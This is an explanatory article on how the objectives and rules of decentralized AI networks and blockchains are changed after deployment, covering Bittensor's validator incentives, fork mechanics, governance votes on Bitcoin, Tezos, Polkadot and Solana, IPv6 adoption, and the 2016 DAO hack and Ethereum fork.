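# Changing the objectives of decentralized AI networks after deployment

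## What is a decentralized AI network, and where is its objective kept?

A decentralized AI network is an AI system whose training, operation or rewards come from many independent parties under shared software rules, with no single owner by design. Some of these networks pay strangers for AI work, some train one model on machines that belong to many people, and some consist of software agents running on computers that no one party controls. Each has an objective, which is what its builders designed it to produce more of. The objective may be a reward formula, a quantity that training minimizes, or a written specification of behaviour. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues, describes the aim of such systems as collaboration without central oversight between parties with different assets, such as data and computing power. This makes a wrong objective harder to correct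 than it would be in a company's own product, because someone has to propose the change and people with no obligation to the proposer have to run it.

Bittensor is a network that pays for AI work in its own digital token, TAO. Miners supply the work, such as answers to prompts, and validators score it. The scores determine the miners' pay. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) counts 121,567 wallets on the network between March 2023 and February 2025, of which 106,839 had acted as miners and 37,642 as validators (a wallet could do both in different parts of the network). There is often no answer key to check validators' scores against, so Bittensor's payment formula pays validators for agreeing with one another. It weights each validator's scores by its stake, the tokens committed to the network behind that validator.

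Suppose validators with 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the stake give one miner scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Under the rule in Bittensor's *Emissions*, the consensus is the highest score that about half the stake supports, here 0.5, and the chain lowers any higher score to that level. The validator who gave 0.6 gets no credit for the part above 0.5, and the one who gave 0.2 loses credit for scoring too low. Across dozens of miners, every honest validator differs from the consensus on at least one. A validator who calculates the consensus from the published scores and submits it, without checking the miners, can earn more per token than any honest validator.

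Some validators copied other validators' weights instead of doing the work themselves. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, reported that copiers were receiving as much credit as validators who did the work, and sometimes more. It also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a validator maximizes its pay for a single round by reporting the consensus. The formula paid validators for agreement, although its designers wanted accurate checking.

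No company employed the validators, so nobody could order them to score miners themselves. The developers could only change the rules, so they added a feature that encrypts scores for a set period before publishing them. Validators who copy scores can then only copy old ones. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, the people who run each part of the network must enable and configure the feature themselves, and it fails where miners' rankings barely change, because old scores are still accurate enough to copy.

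Another mismatch was that better work, even as the network itself measured it, brought miners little extra pay. Lui and Sun found that miners' rewards followed their performance scores only weakly, with correlations of roughly 0.10 to 0.30, while validators' rewards followed stake closely, at 0.80 to 0.95. The performance scores came from the validators, so they are a poor guide to quality wherever validators copied. The data also stop just before a large rule change in February 2025.

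### A ledger without a treasurer

Bittensor runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Most of the vocabulary for describing changes to decentralized networks comes from blockchains, and a small invented ledger is enough to explain it.

Twelve neighbours repair each other's belongings and keep accounts in tokens. Each neighbour's computer, called a node, stores a full copy of the ledger and checks every new page, called a block, before adding it. The checks, called consensus rules, require that nobody spends tokens they lack, that every entry carries a valid signature, and that each repair creates at most four new tokens for the person who did it. Those new tokens are the ledger's emission. Because all twelve nodes run the same checks, their copies agree without a treasurer or anyone else in charge.

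The computers that keep a blockchain need a way to decide who adds the next block. In Bitcoin, miners race to solve a puzzle using computing power, and the winner adds the block. Many later networks use stake, which is tokens that holders commit to the network. Validators confirm blocks, and their influence is proportional to the stake behind them. Bittensor uses these terms differently. In its markets, mining means producing AI work and validating means scoring that work. Neither has anything to do with adding blocks to the chain, as Bittensor's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* makes clear.

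Suppose the neighbours find four tokens per repair too generous and cut the maximum to three. A neighbour who never installs the new software will still accept the new pages, because a three-token repair also passes the old test. This is a soft fork, a change that only tightens the rules. Enough of the people who add pages must enforce it, or four-token entries will keep appearing.

Raising the maximum to six, by contrast, is a hard fork, meaning a change that makes valid what was invalid before. The old software rejects any page containing a six-token repair, along with every page built on top of it. If all twelve neighbours install the new software, they still share one ledger. If seven install it and five refuse, the ledger splits in two as soon as somebody records a six-token repair, which is called a chain split. Both ledgers contain the same history up to that page, and everyone keeps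 their old tokens on each, but from then on each group adds pages only to its own ledger.

Nodes check that payments follow the rules, but people have to notice when the rules reward the wrong thing. The neighbours want belongings that work, but their rules pay for each repair. A member who mends a kettle badly three times therefore earns three times as much as one who mends it properly once, and every page that records the bad repairs is valid.

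### Markets, joint training and agents

Where that error would sit in an AI network depends on the kind of network.

Bittensor is a collection of markets for AI work, called subnets, each with its own task, scoring rule and token. Miners do the work on their own machines, while the chain records the scores and pays out. Part of the objective is kept in each subnet's scoring model, the code that turns a miner's response into a number. Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms* compares it to the objective function of a machine-learning model and advises subnet creators to expect frequent updates, since miners will pursue whatever raises their score, whether or not the creators intended it. Another part is kept in the chain's own code, which combines the validators' scores and divides new tokens between subnets. According to Bittensor, the formula for dividing tokens followed flows of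 TAO from November 2025 to June 2026 and token prices afterwards. A bad rule in the chain's code can harm a subnet even if its scoring model is excellent. For example, the chain paid validators for agreeing with each other, which led to score-copying and worse checking inside the subnets.

In joint training, many parties contribute to a single model. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives two recent examples. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, across a pool of computers open to anyone. Parties with no reason to trust one another trained Covenant-72B over the public internet. In federated learning, a related arrangement, several hospitals might train one model together, with each hospital keeping its patient records on site and sending only updates to the model.

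During training, the objective is kept in the training loss, a measure of the model's error that each round is meant to reduce. (In reinforcement learning, the method behind INTELLECT-2, training is meant to increase a reward instead.) The aggregation rule, which merges everyone's contributions, also contains part of the objective. Federated averaging, a common method, weights each update by the amount of data behind it, so a model for ten hospitals may end up suiting the largest one best. Somebody has to choose the rule, and Singh and colleagues point out that federated learning usually depends on a central coordinator, which concentrates control in a few hands even though the data stay spread out.

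After training, a model's objective is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and no longer in the loss function. Editing the loss function then has no effect until someone retrains the model, and retraining doesn't change copies that other people have already downloaded. Hu and Rong describe how altered versions of openly released models circulate without any creator being able to recall them.

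In one of the three kinds, AI agents run on infrastructure that nobody owns. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as posting messages or moving money. Hu and Rong's extreme case is Spore.fun, where each agent issues its own token, pays for its own computing, and runs inside sealed hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot see into. When the market value of its token crosses a threshold, the agent produces offspring with random changes to traits such as prompt style and posting frequency.

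Such an agent's objective is kept in its prompt (the written instructions it runs on), its harness (the surrounding software that sets its tools, memory and limits) and smart contracts (programs that a blockchain stores and executes). Changing what the agent does therefore doesn't require retraining a model. Hu and Rong, who analyse decentralized AI in six layers from model weights to ownership, argue that the harness affects a deployed agent's behaviour more than the model does. On Spore.fun, the contract code deserves at least as much attention as the harness. Only agents whose tokens reach the threshold leave descendants, whatever their prompts, so the population is selected for market value, and rewriting one agent's prompt would not change that.

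A network can also be of more than one kind. For example, a subnet can pay its miners to train a model. One objective is then in the scoring rule and another is in the training loss, and correcting one may not change the other.

### Four steps in a change

Changing a network's objective involves at least four steps: deciding on a new specification, releasing software that implements it, getting participants to adopt the software, and getting the network's behaviour to change as intended. The first three can succeed without the fourth. For example, the neighbours might vote to pay only for repairs that last a month, and one of them might write the program and the others install it. Members may then start turning away old kettles, leaving them broken, because repairs to new ones are more likely to last the month.

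Real networks show the same gaps. *NEAR Governance Approves 24-Month Path to 1.6% Issuance* (Brooks, 2026) reported in November that governance on the NEAR blockchain had approved lowering the cap on new tokens created each year from 2.5 to 1.6 per cent over 24 months. The network had not yet changed, because the plan still needed ratification by a Security Council and adoption by the validators, whose staking income it would reduce.

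In Bittensor, releasing a new rule is almost the same as adopting it. The chain stores its own rules as code, and according to Bittensor's *Running a node*, each node applies new rules automatically at the upgrade block, without a restart. Node operators therefore have to act only if they want to refuse a rule. This makes upgrades fast, and Bittensor's *Releases* lists eleven for July and August 2026.

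However, automatic upgrades change only the rules on the chain. Scoring code runs on the validators' own machines, so a subnet creator who rewrites the scoring model still has to persuade validators to run the new version. Behaviour can lag even after everyone has adopted a change. Hiding scores makes it less profitable for validators to copy one another, but it cannot make them evaluate carefully, and copying may remain profitable in a subnet where rankings don't change.

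Anyone can publish corrected weights for a released model, and each holder of the old weights decides whether to adopt them. If an agent runs on contract code that its makers left no way to change, there may be nobody who can adopt a correction.

### Who holds special powers

"Decentralized" often describes a network's design or ambition, and many networks described this way still have a party with powers that other participants lack. In Bittensor, for example, changes to the protocol go through a master permission called sudo, which three keys of the Opentensor Foundation control jointly, and the network held no on-chain votes as of mid-2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. Only approved authorities may add blocks, and running a node or holding TAO does not make someone an authority, although Bittensor's *Chain consensus* includes a plan to move to selection by stake. The foundation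 could therefore change what the chain pays for, but it has no such control over the people who respond to the payments.

The technology does not require this arrangement. Polkadot, a blockchain project whose software kit Bittensor also uses, documents two ways to install new rules on a chain of this type. A holder of the sudo key can install them directly, or token holders can approve them in a referendum. Either way, the new rules take effect at once. Networks with very similar software can therefore differ completely in who may rewrite it.

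People can also gain special power by holding many tokens, without having any special key. Lui and Sun found that in more than half of Bittensor's subnets, under 1 per cent of the wallets held a majority of the stake. With tokens distributed like that, a rule that gives every token an equal say would let a few holders decide.

Technical architecture is also an unreliable guide to whether a network is decentralized. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, compared ten AI-token projects and found that only one, Cortex, ran its AI on the blockchain. Mafrur concluded that many resemble ordinary centralized AI services with token payments and voting added. The criticism is fair when one firm's servers do the computing, but off-chain computing alone does not make a project centralized, since Bittensor's many thousands of miners also work off the chain.

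Who holds these powers can also change, so an accurate description can become outdated. In April 2025, Mafrur wrote that Bittensor's token holders make decisions collectively. By mid-2026, the developers had removed the code for the network's voting senate, and its planned replacement was not yet running.

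## How do networks without an owner change their rules?

A blockchain's rules are whatever its nodes check, so a rule changes when enough people run software that checks something different. In Bitcoin, supporters of a change have to persuade operators, who each choose which software to run. Tezos and Polkadot hold votes that replace the code on every node, and some networks let a key holder install new rules directly. These procedures differ in who can propose a change, who can block it, and what happens to the many people in any large network who ignore the process.

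### Written proposals and rough consensus

Anyone can propose a change to Bitcoin by writing a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP), a public document that describes the change and the reasons for it. *Updated BIP Process* (Murch, 2025) sets out the current procedure. The proposer raises the idea on a developers' mailing list and then drafts the text. A volunteer editor gives the draft a number if it is on topic, properly formatted and of some interest to other people. The proposer marks the BIP complete once it is finished, with working code and tests where needed. The formal procedure ends there, because no body decides whether Bitcoin adopts a proposal. Software projects can include the change or ignore it, and each node operator chooses which software to run.

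Several groups can hold up a change, though nobody has a formal veto. The maintainers of Bitcoin Core, the program that most nodes run, can decline to add the code. The editors who process proposals have no say over their merits but can delay them by not acting. Spears (2026), in *Bitcoin's BIP process gets first overhaul in 9 years*, reports that in early 2024 Bitcoin had only one editor, who lacked the time for the job, and submissions waited for months. Five more editors joined that April.

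Developers aim for rough consensus. Murch defines this standard only for changes to the proposal process itself, where it requires at least a month of open discussion, meaningful engagement, and no substantiated objection left unaddressed. Participants don't count votes. They can overrule an objection if they generally agree that it has been answered, but they have to give their reasons. The standard is hard to apply even to these procedural changes. Murch told Spears that because the process has no defined set of participants, it is not obvious how to measure whether they agree.

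An operator who does nothing stays on the old rules. This is harmless after a soft fork, but after a hard fork it leaves the operator on a separate network.

Zcash, a payment network built for privacy, adds opinion polls to this procedure. Shielded Labs' *Governance Overview* states that the polls are not binding and that changes take effect only when participants adopt the software. In November 2026 the organisers put five questions to coin holders, an advisory panel and several community groups, and miners could answer them in the blocks they mined. Four questions were about grant funding, and the fifth was whether to cut the target time between blocks from 25 seconds to 20.

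Someone still has to interpret a poll's results. According to *NU7.1 Polling Results* (2026), 146 of the advisory panel's 202 members voted, and 72.4 per cent of them supported faster blocks. On funding, 59.6 per cent wanted to keep the existing grants programme as it was, and 54.1 per cent supported a new development and legal defence fund. The organisers had told voters they could support conflicting proposals. ZecHub, a community group with 23 voters, split 11 to 11 on the new fund. The Zcash Foundation's *ZCAP Polling Results* (2026) describes the panel's poll as one of several run in parallel, and there is no formula for combining them. Five organisations, including the foundation and Shielded Labs, were to judge whether any proposal had rough consensus, with a runoff if more than one had broad support. This gives them considerable influence over what counts as agreement, although they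 cannot make anyone install the resulting software.

Zcash also treats inattentive operators differently than Bitcoin does. Its node programs have traditionally shut down some months after release unless the operator updates them, so an operator who does nothing drops off the network instead of continuing under old rules.

### Miner signalling

Bitcoin's developers ask miners to signal in the blocks they produce when they are ready to enforce a soft fork, because discussion doesn't reliably show whether they are. *Version bits with timeout and delay* (Wuille, Todd and colleagues, 2015), known as BIP 9, specified the standard method. Developers release software with the new rule switched off and assign the rule one bit in a field that every block carries. From a start date about a month after the release, miners who are ready set that bit to 1. The software counts the signals over fixed periods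 of 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks. If at least 1,916 blocks (95 per cent) in one period carry the signal, the change locks in. After one more period, which gives others time to upgrade, every node with the new software enforces the rule. If the change hasn't locked in after a year, the attempt fails and later proposals can reuse the bit.

Under these numbers, 101 blocks without the signal in each period are enough to stop a change. Miners with slightly more than 5 per cent of the computing power can therefore block it for the whole year, even if they haven't read about the proposal. Ordinary node operators aren't counted, and if they do nothing, their software warns them that an unknown upgrade is under way. After activation, it keeps accepting blocks without checking the new rule.

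A signal is also weak evidence that a miner will enforce a rule. Bitcoin.org's alert *Some Miners Generating Invalid Blocks* (2015) describes what happened when an earlier soft fork reached its 95 per cent threshold that July. A small miner who had not upgraded produced an invalid block, as expected. But miners with roughly half of the network's computing power, who had signalled support for the new rule, were building on new blocks without fully checking them, and they extended the invalid chain.

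*Version bits with lock-in by height* (Fry and Dashjr, 2017) objects that BIP 9 gives a small minority of miners a veto over rules that full nodes ultimately enforce. Fry and Dashjr's alternative, BIP 8, lowers the threshold to 1,815 blocks, or 90 per cent, and adds an optional setting that requires miners to signal in the final period before the deadline. Once 201 blocks in that period have failed to signal, nodes reject any further block that doesn't, which guarantees that the change locks in. Fry and Dashjr recommend this setting for any soft fork that a significant share of miners is likely to oppose on political grounds.

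The guarantee applies only among nodes that use the setting. If most miners refuse to signal, nodes with the setting on reject the majority's blocks while other nodes accept them, and the two groups can follow different chains for a long time. Bitcoin's block-size dispute and the later dispute over BIP-110 involved similar forced signalling. BIP 8 has never activated a change on Bitcoin's main network, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP-8 (Version Bits with Lock-in by Height)*.

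Taproot, a change to Bitcoin's payment rules intended partly to improve privacy, had broad support by 2021, but there was no such agreement on how to deploy soft forks, according to *On Building Consensus and Speedy Trial*. The compromise, called Speedy Trial, was a short test of whether miners were willing to support the upgrade. *BIP341* (ajtowns, 2021) lists a 90 per cent threshold, a window from 24 April to 11 August 2021, and no activation before block 709,632, which developers expected in mid-November. There was no fallback, so the attempt would have failed without enough signals (LearnBitcoin, *BIP 9 (VersionBits)*). Supporters of forced activation could accept the trial because a failure would delay them by only a few months, and opponents could accept it because it forced nobody. Miners reached the threshold on 11 June, as reported in The Block's *Taproot, Bitcoin's long-in-the-making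 upgrade, achieves activation lock-in* (2021), which left node operators about five months to upgrade.

### Votes that install the new code

Some networks use binding on-chain governance, in which the software that counts the votes also replaces the rules. Tezos has done this since its launch in 2018. Its validators, called bakers, vote in proportion to their stake, including stake that other holders have delegated to them. Any baker can propose new protocol code. The proposal with the most support goes to a first vote, then a pause for testing, then a second vote. To pass each vote, a proposal needs yes votes from 80 per cent of the stake that votes yes or no, and turnout must meet a quorum that adjusts to turnout in earlier votes. If it passes both, the network switches to the new code at a fixed block after a final preparation period.

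Bakers can block a change on Tezos by voting no if they hold just over 20 per cent of the stake that votes yes or no. Bakers who don't vote don't affect that percentage, but they can cause the vote to miss its quorum. Holders who have delegated their tokens and forgotten about them in effect vote the way their baker does.

On Polkadot, any token holder who puts down a deposit can propose a referendum. Under OpenGov, the voting system Polkadot introduced in 2023, holders can multiply their votes by up to six by locking their tokens for longer. For the referendums with the widest powers, which include replacing the chain's code, the required approval started very high and fell towards a simple majority over 28 days, and the required turnout fell over the same period. A controversial proposal therefore needs either overwhelming early support or a lasting majority. However, a change that few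 people notice can pass on a low turnout if it survives long enough.

In both networks, a node operator who does nothing ends up on the new rules. Someone who objects has to find or write other software and persuade people to join. On Bitcoin, supporters of a change have to do this work.

### Solana's vote of August 2026

Solana, a large proof-of-stake blockchain, launched a voting system in 2026 that records votes on the chain but does not automatically install the changes they approve. Solana's *Governance FAQ* describes a successful vote as a mandate to proceed, and a separate technical document specifies the change. Anyone can draft a proposal, but only a validator with at least 100,000 SOL of active stake can submit it. Validators with 15 per cent of all stake must then support holding a vote, or the proposal expires after about two weeks. To pass, a proposal needs votes from a third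 of all stake, and two-thirds of the stake that takes part must vote in favour. Abstentions count as taking part, so they make a proposal harder to pass. These thresholds came from a draft constitution that validators were voting on in the same period.

Solana's validators voted on SGP-0002, a proposal to double the rate at which the network's inflation falls each year, from 15 to 30 per cent. The Defiant's *Solana Validators Approve Doubling Disinflation in First Governance Vote* gives the final tally as 176.29 million SOL in favour, 66.19 million against and 20.63 million abstaining. Support was therefore 67.00 per cent, just above the required 66.67 per cent.

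The margin depended on a repair to the voting software. SOL holders can delegate their SOL to a validator, who votes on their behalf, but can override the validator and vote their own stake. According to Solana's *svmgov Program Reference*, if an override arrived before the validator had voted, the program stored the ballot and applied it when the validator voted. If the validator never voted, the stored ballot could drop out of the count. EconoTimes' *Solana Governance Vote Backs Faster Disinflation After Bug Fix* reports that the security firm Asymmetric Research told the Solana Foundation of the flaw on 10 July, and that the repair went live on 3 August, three weeks before voting opened.

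The repair saved 212 ballots worth 2.81 million SOL, from people who had delegated to 102 validators, none of whom voted. Asymmetric Research estimated that support would have been 66.65 per cent under the earlier software, just short of the requirement. The published totals give the same figure if all 212 ballots were in favour, since removing them from both the support and the total leaves 173.48 million SOL out of 260.30 million. The estimate assumes that nobody would have voted differently under the earlier software, which is a substantial assumption when the margin is this small. Still, the way a program stored early ballots probably determined whether a monetary policy passed.

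One exchange, Kraken, also had the power to decide the vote. Hours before voting closed, its larger validator switched about 8.1 million SOL from against to in favour. Without the switch, support would have been about 63.9 per cent, counting abstentions as Solana's rules require, and the proposal would have failed. The Defiant concluded that the switch did not change the outcome, but its figure of 69.4 per cent support without the switch leaves out abstentions.

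Solana's emission did not change when the vote passed. As of October, developers still had to accept and activate a technical proposal, SIMD-0550, before the new schedule could take effect.

### A privileged key

The fastest procedure is to let whoever holds a special key install new rules. Others can request a change, but only the key holder can make or refuse it. In Bittensor, where the foundation controls the key, nodes move to the new rules even if their operators do nothing. This helps a young network with frequent bugs, because a key holder can correct a mistake in hours, while a vote would take weeks.

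Keyholders can also have power over a voting system. According to Solana, the administrator of its voting program can use a key to change the minimum stake for submitting a proposal, the 15 per cent support requirement, and the time for discussion and voting. The August repair likewise depended on somebody's ability to replace the voting code shortly before a vote. The repair saved ballots that the program would otherwise have lost, but anyone who can edit the program that counts the votes has a part in governing the network.

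### Why a better rule may not spread

A change can have wide support and still go nowhere, because each participant's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose that people on the old and new rules cannot deal with one another, as after a hard fork. Being on a network is worth *a* multiplied by the share of participants who are on it. The new rule adds a quality gain *q* for everyone who uses it, and switching costs *c*. If a share *p* has already moved, one more participant gains by switching when

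*ap* + *q* − *c* > *a*(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the share that has to move before anyone else wants to:

*p* > (*a* + *c* − *q*) / 2*a*.

If *a* = 10, *q* = 2 and *c* = 1, the threshold is (10 + 1 − 2) / 20, or 45 per cent.

| Share already on the new rule | Value of switching | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | 3 | 8 |
| 45% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 70% | 8 | 3 |
| 100% | 11 | 0 |

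If everyone moved, each participant would have 11 instead of the current 10, but the first to move would have only 1. Both "everyone stays" and "everyone moves" are stable, because nobody gains by being the exception, and the quality of the new rule does not determine which one happens. In the middle of the table, when 45 per cent have moved, everyone has 5.5, about half of what they started with. A group big enough to bring the others along would have to accept that loss and trust that the rest would follow.

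*The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière, Bouvard and Casamatta, 2019) models Bitcoin mining as a game played over time, in which a miner's reward is worth something only if others build on the same chain. It shows that all miners following the longest chain is an equilibrium, meaning that no miner gains by acting differently while the others keep to it. But there are other equilibria in which the chain forks, sometimes permanently. Miners who have recently earned rewards on one branch have a reason to stay on it and keep it alive, because they can't spend new coins immediately and would lose them if everyone left. The simple formula treats the cost of switching as fixed, but in practice it can grow the longer a split lasts.

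*Blockchain Upgrade as a Coordination Game* (Barrera and Hurder, 2018) applies the same kind of reasoning to upgrades. Participants in real networks also disagree about the new rule itself, which the formula can represent by giving each person a different *q*. With the numbers above, somebody would need a personal gain of more than 11 to move first, which is more than the entire network is worth to them. Someone with a gain of 6 would move once a quarter of the others had. An upgrade then spreads only if each group that moves brings the total up to the next group's threshold, so two networks with the same average opinion of a change can end up on different rules.

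The formula helps explain these procedures. Signalling lets people find out what others intend before they switch. A miner who sees 95 per cent support can expect 10.5 from moving and 0.5 from staying, and no longer has to fear going first. A soft fork avoids most of the problem for ordinary users, because those who upgrade can still transact with those who don't. Switching then gives *a* + *q* − *c* instead of *a*, so it is worthwhile whenever *q* is larger than *c*, even for the first person. Miners still have to coordinate, since they lose their reward if others reject their block.

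The changes that matter most for an AI network's objective are unlikely to be soft forks. If every node calculates what each miner earns, nodes using the old reward formula will reject the different payments that a new formula produces, so all nodes have to switch together.

Automatic upgrades deal with this by moving everyone at once, so participants start in the bottom row of the table. Returning to the old rule is then difficult for the same reason. Suppose the new rule is worse by 2 and switching back means a loss of 1. Nobody gains by switching back until 45 per cent have done so, although everybody would be better off if they all did. A network that installs changes automatically can therefore correct a bad objective quickly, but it can just as easily get stuck with a bad correction. In either case, the fact that people keep using a rule is poor evidence that they like it.

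### The long move to IPv6

The Internet has faced the same difficulty for longer than any blockchain. Every device on it needs an address, and the original system, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion. In December 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, published a replacement called IPv6 with vastly more addresses. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. When large websites and Internet providers launched IPv6 permanently in June 2012, fewer than 1 per cent of Google's users reached it over IPv6. By 2025 the share was approaching half in Google's measurements and was around 40 per cent in those of APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, which tests users through online advertisements.

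A device with only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so the designers planned for a long period in which devices would run both. This removed the penalty for moving first, because early adopters kept full access to the old network. In the model, switching gave them *a* + *q* − *c*, and no one had to wait for 45 per cent of the others. But *q* was close to zero, since nearly everything on the Internet was still reachable over IPv4, and *c* recurred, because operators had two systems to run and secure. The main benefit, being able to switch IPv4 off, would come only after almost everyone had moved. Meanwhile, engineers found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which eased the shortage.

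IPv6 spread where someone had their own reason to pay for it. Reliance Jio built a new mobile network in India for hundreds of millions of customers and used IPv6 from its launch in 2016, because it could not get enough IPv4 addresses at a reasonable price. In 2025 a large majority of users in India and France had IPv6, compared with around a tenth in Spain, although the technology was the same in all three countries. In most cases the operators' customers did not have to decide anything, so a few large operators could spread IPv6 when millions of separate choices had not. Keeping IPv4 has also become more expensive, as Amazon's cloud service began charging for every public IPv4 address in February 2024.

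The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, has published several studies of why some protocols spread and others don't. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared past cases and found that early success depended most on whether the protocol met a real need and whether people could adopt it one at a time and benefit before others joined. Good technical design mattered less. They also stressed that the people who have to deploy a protocol should be the ones who benefit from it. IPv6 met a real need of the Internet as a whole, but for years the companies that had to install it had no pressing need for it.

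Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, recommended that a plan for such a change explain the incentives of each group that has to act, divide the transition into phases, specify how to measure progress, and include a fallback in case the plan fails. One way to avoid a drawn-out transition is a flag day, a date on which everyone switches at once. The ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor, did this on 1 January 1983, when it had a few hundred computers and the US Defense Department could tell their operators to switch. Today's Internet is far too large for that, and nobody has the authority to order it. Blockchains can still have flag days because every node counts the same blocks, but a shared block count doesn't give anyone the authority to make operators switch.

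By these standards BIP 9 is a fairly good plan, with phases, a public measure of progress and a defined way to fail. But it offers nothing to miners who would lose money from the change, and only miners can signal that they are ready, although wallets, exchanges and ordinary nodes also have to adapt.

Even a well-designed upgrade mechanism can stop working if nobody uses it. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) describes how this happened with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS always had a field for announcing a newer version, but years passed between versions, and many servers came to fail when they received a version number they didn't recognise. The designers of TLS 1.3 had to leave the old number in that field and announce the real version elsewhere. Some browsers now send meaningless values so that software that can't handle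 unfamiliar values fails early, while it is still easy to repair. Thomson and Pauly recommend using a protocol's means of change regularly, before anyone needs them urgently. Bitcoin went more than four years between its major upgrades of 2017 and 2021, while Bittensor's frequent releases keep its upgrade mechanism in regular use.

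## Can a network undo harm that its own rules allowed?

Changing a rule does not undo its past effects. If a faulty rule has sent money to the wrong people, participants have to decide separately whether to alter the record of who owns what. Ethereum's participants faced that decision in June 2016, less than a year after the network launched. Ethereum is a blockchain that runs smart contracts and records payments in its own token, ether. At the time, miners added its blocks, as in Bitcoin.

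### The DAO and its missing ether

The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract. People sent it ether in return for tokens and were to vote on which projects to fund. According to *Revisiting "The DAO"*, a history by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, the fund had raised about 11.5 million ether by late May 2016. That was worth roughly $150 million and made up around 14 per cent of all the ether in existence.

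Token holders who wanted to leave could "split" from the fund. The contract then moved their share of the ether into a new fund, called a child DAO, where it had to stay for at least 27 days.

The contract carried out the steps of a split in the wrong order. It moved the holder's share, then paid out any rewards due, and only then set the holder's balance to zero. On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can start that contract's code. The attacker used a contract that called the split function again when it received the payment, while the balance still showed the full amount. Someone entitled to 100 ether could therefore take 100 ether many times in a single transaction. On 17 June the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a child DAO this way. Ethereum's nodes accepted every step because the transactions broke none of the network's rules.

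Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained the flaw the same day, and pointed out in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days, even if nobody did anything. The designers had not intended the waiting period as a defence against theft, but it gave everyone else time to respond.

### From a freeze to a fork

Volunteers calling themselves the Robin Hood Group used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether, about 8.1 million, into child DAOs of their own. They could also have attacked the attacker's child DAO, but the attacker could have done the same to theirs. BitMEX notes that both sides could have automated these attacks and continued them forever.

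Buterin's post also described a proposed soft fork, under which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. Two days before the fork was due to start, the computer-science blog Hacking Distributed (2016) showed that it would expose the network to attack. Miners would have had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and they could not have charged a fee if they then rejected it. Anyone could therefore have kept them busy for free by sending long computations that ended with a call to The DAO. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the problem for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the network. Miners withdrew their support within hours, according to Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016).

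The remaining option was a hard fork. Wilcke (2016) set out the plan on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork*. At block 1,920,000, new software would transfer the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a withdrawal contract, where token holders could reclaim one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. An online poll called Carbonvote, which weighted votes by the ether behind them, would decide whether Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, followed the fork by default.

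*Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that 87.28 per cent of the vote favoured the fork. However, only about 4.5 million ether, roughly 5.5 per cent of the supply, was used to vote, so the holders of less than 5 per cent of all ether had actively supported the fork. The DAO had held more than twice the amount of ether used in the vote. The votes were counted 26,000 blocks before the fork, or about four days at Ethereum's usual pace of one block every 14 seconds.

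Miners also considered what other miners would do. The mining pool Ethpool polled its members, and those with 65 per cent of the computing power represented in the vote opposed the fork. Its operators joined the fork anyway because the other large pools were doing so and they didn't want to mine on a chain that others might abandon. Their decision fits the switching model, and it means the level of adoption is a poor measure of how many people agreed.

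The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 per cent of miners were on the new chain. The miners did not discard any blocks, although Morris (2016), in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*, called the fork a full rollback. The theft is still in Ethereum's history, followed a month later by a transfer that the account owners never signed. Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, the formal record of the fork, describes the fork as an "irregular state change" and notes that Ethereum's general rules stayed the same.

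A minority kept mining the old chain, which became Ethereum Classic. In *Stick a fork in it*, Kiffer, Levin and Mislove measured the effects by running nodes on both networks. The old chain suddenly lost about 90 per cent of its nodes. Its puzzles were still set for the computing power it had before the fork, so the average gap between blocks rose above 1,200 seconds, and the chain took two days to return to normal. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains. But a transaction on one chain was often valid on the other, so people could copy a payment across and move coins the owner had not meant to spend.

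### Was the code the agreement?

A letter signed "The Attacker", which nettime's *Ethereum* (2016) reproduces, argued that the ether was a legitimate reward for using a feature of the contract, and quoted The DAO's terms, under which the code overrode any description of it. Nobody has shown that the attacker wrote the letter, and CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin thought its digital signature looked wrong. Still, the quoted terms are hard to dismiss. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) questioned whether the event counted as a hack, because The DAO had no independent specification of what its code should do. The post argued that if the attacker had lost money through a mistake in the code, the developers would have kept it.

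Supporters of Ethereum Classic made a different argument that did not require defending the attacker. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, compared code to gravity. A piano pushed out of a window will fall, but the person who pushed it can still go to jail. On this view, the chain should record what happened and courts should deal with theft. Arvicco asked who would decide which transactions counted as theft, how anyone could appeal, and why this theft deserved a remedy when others had not received one.

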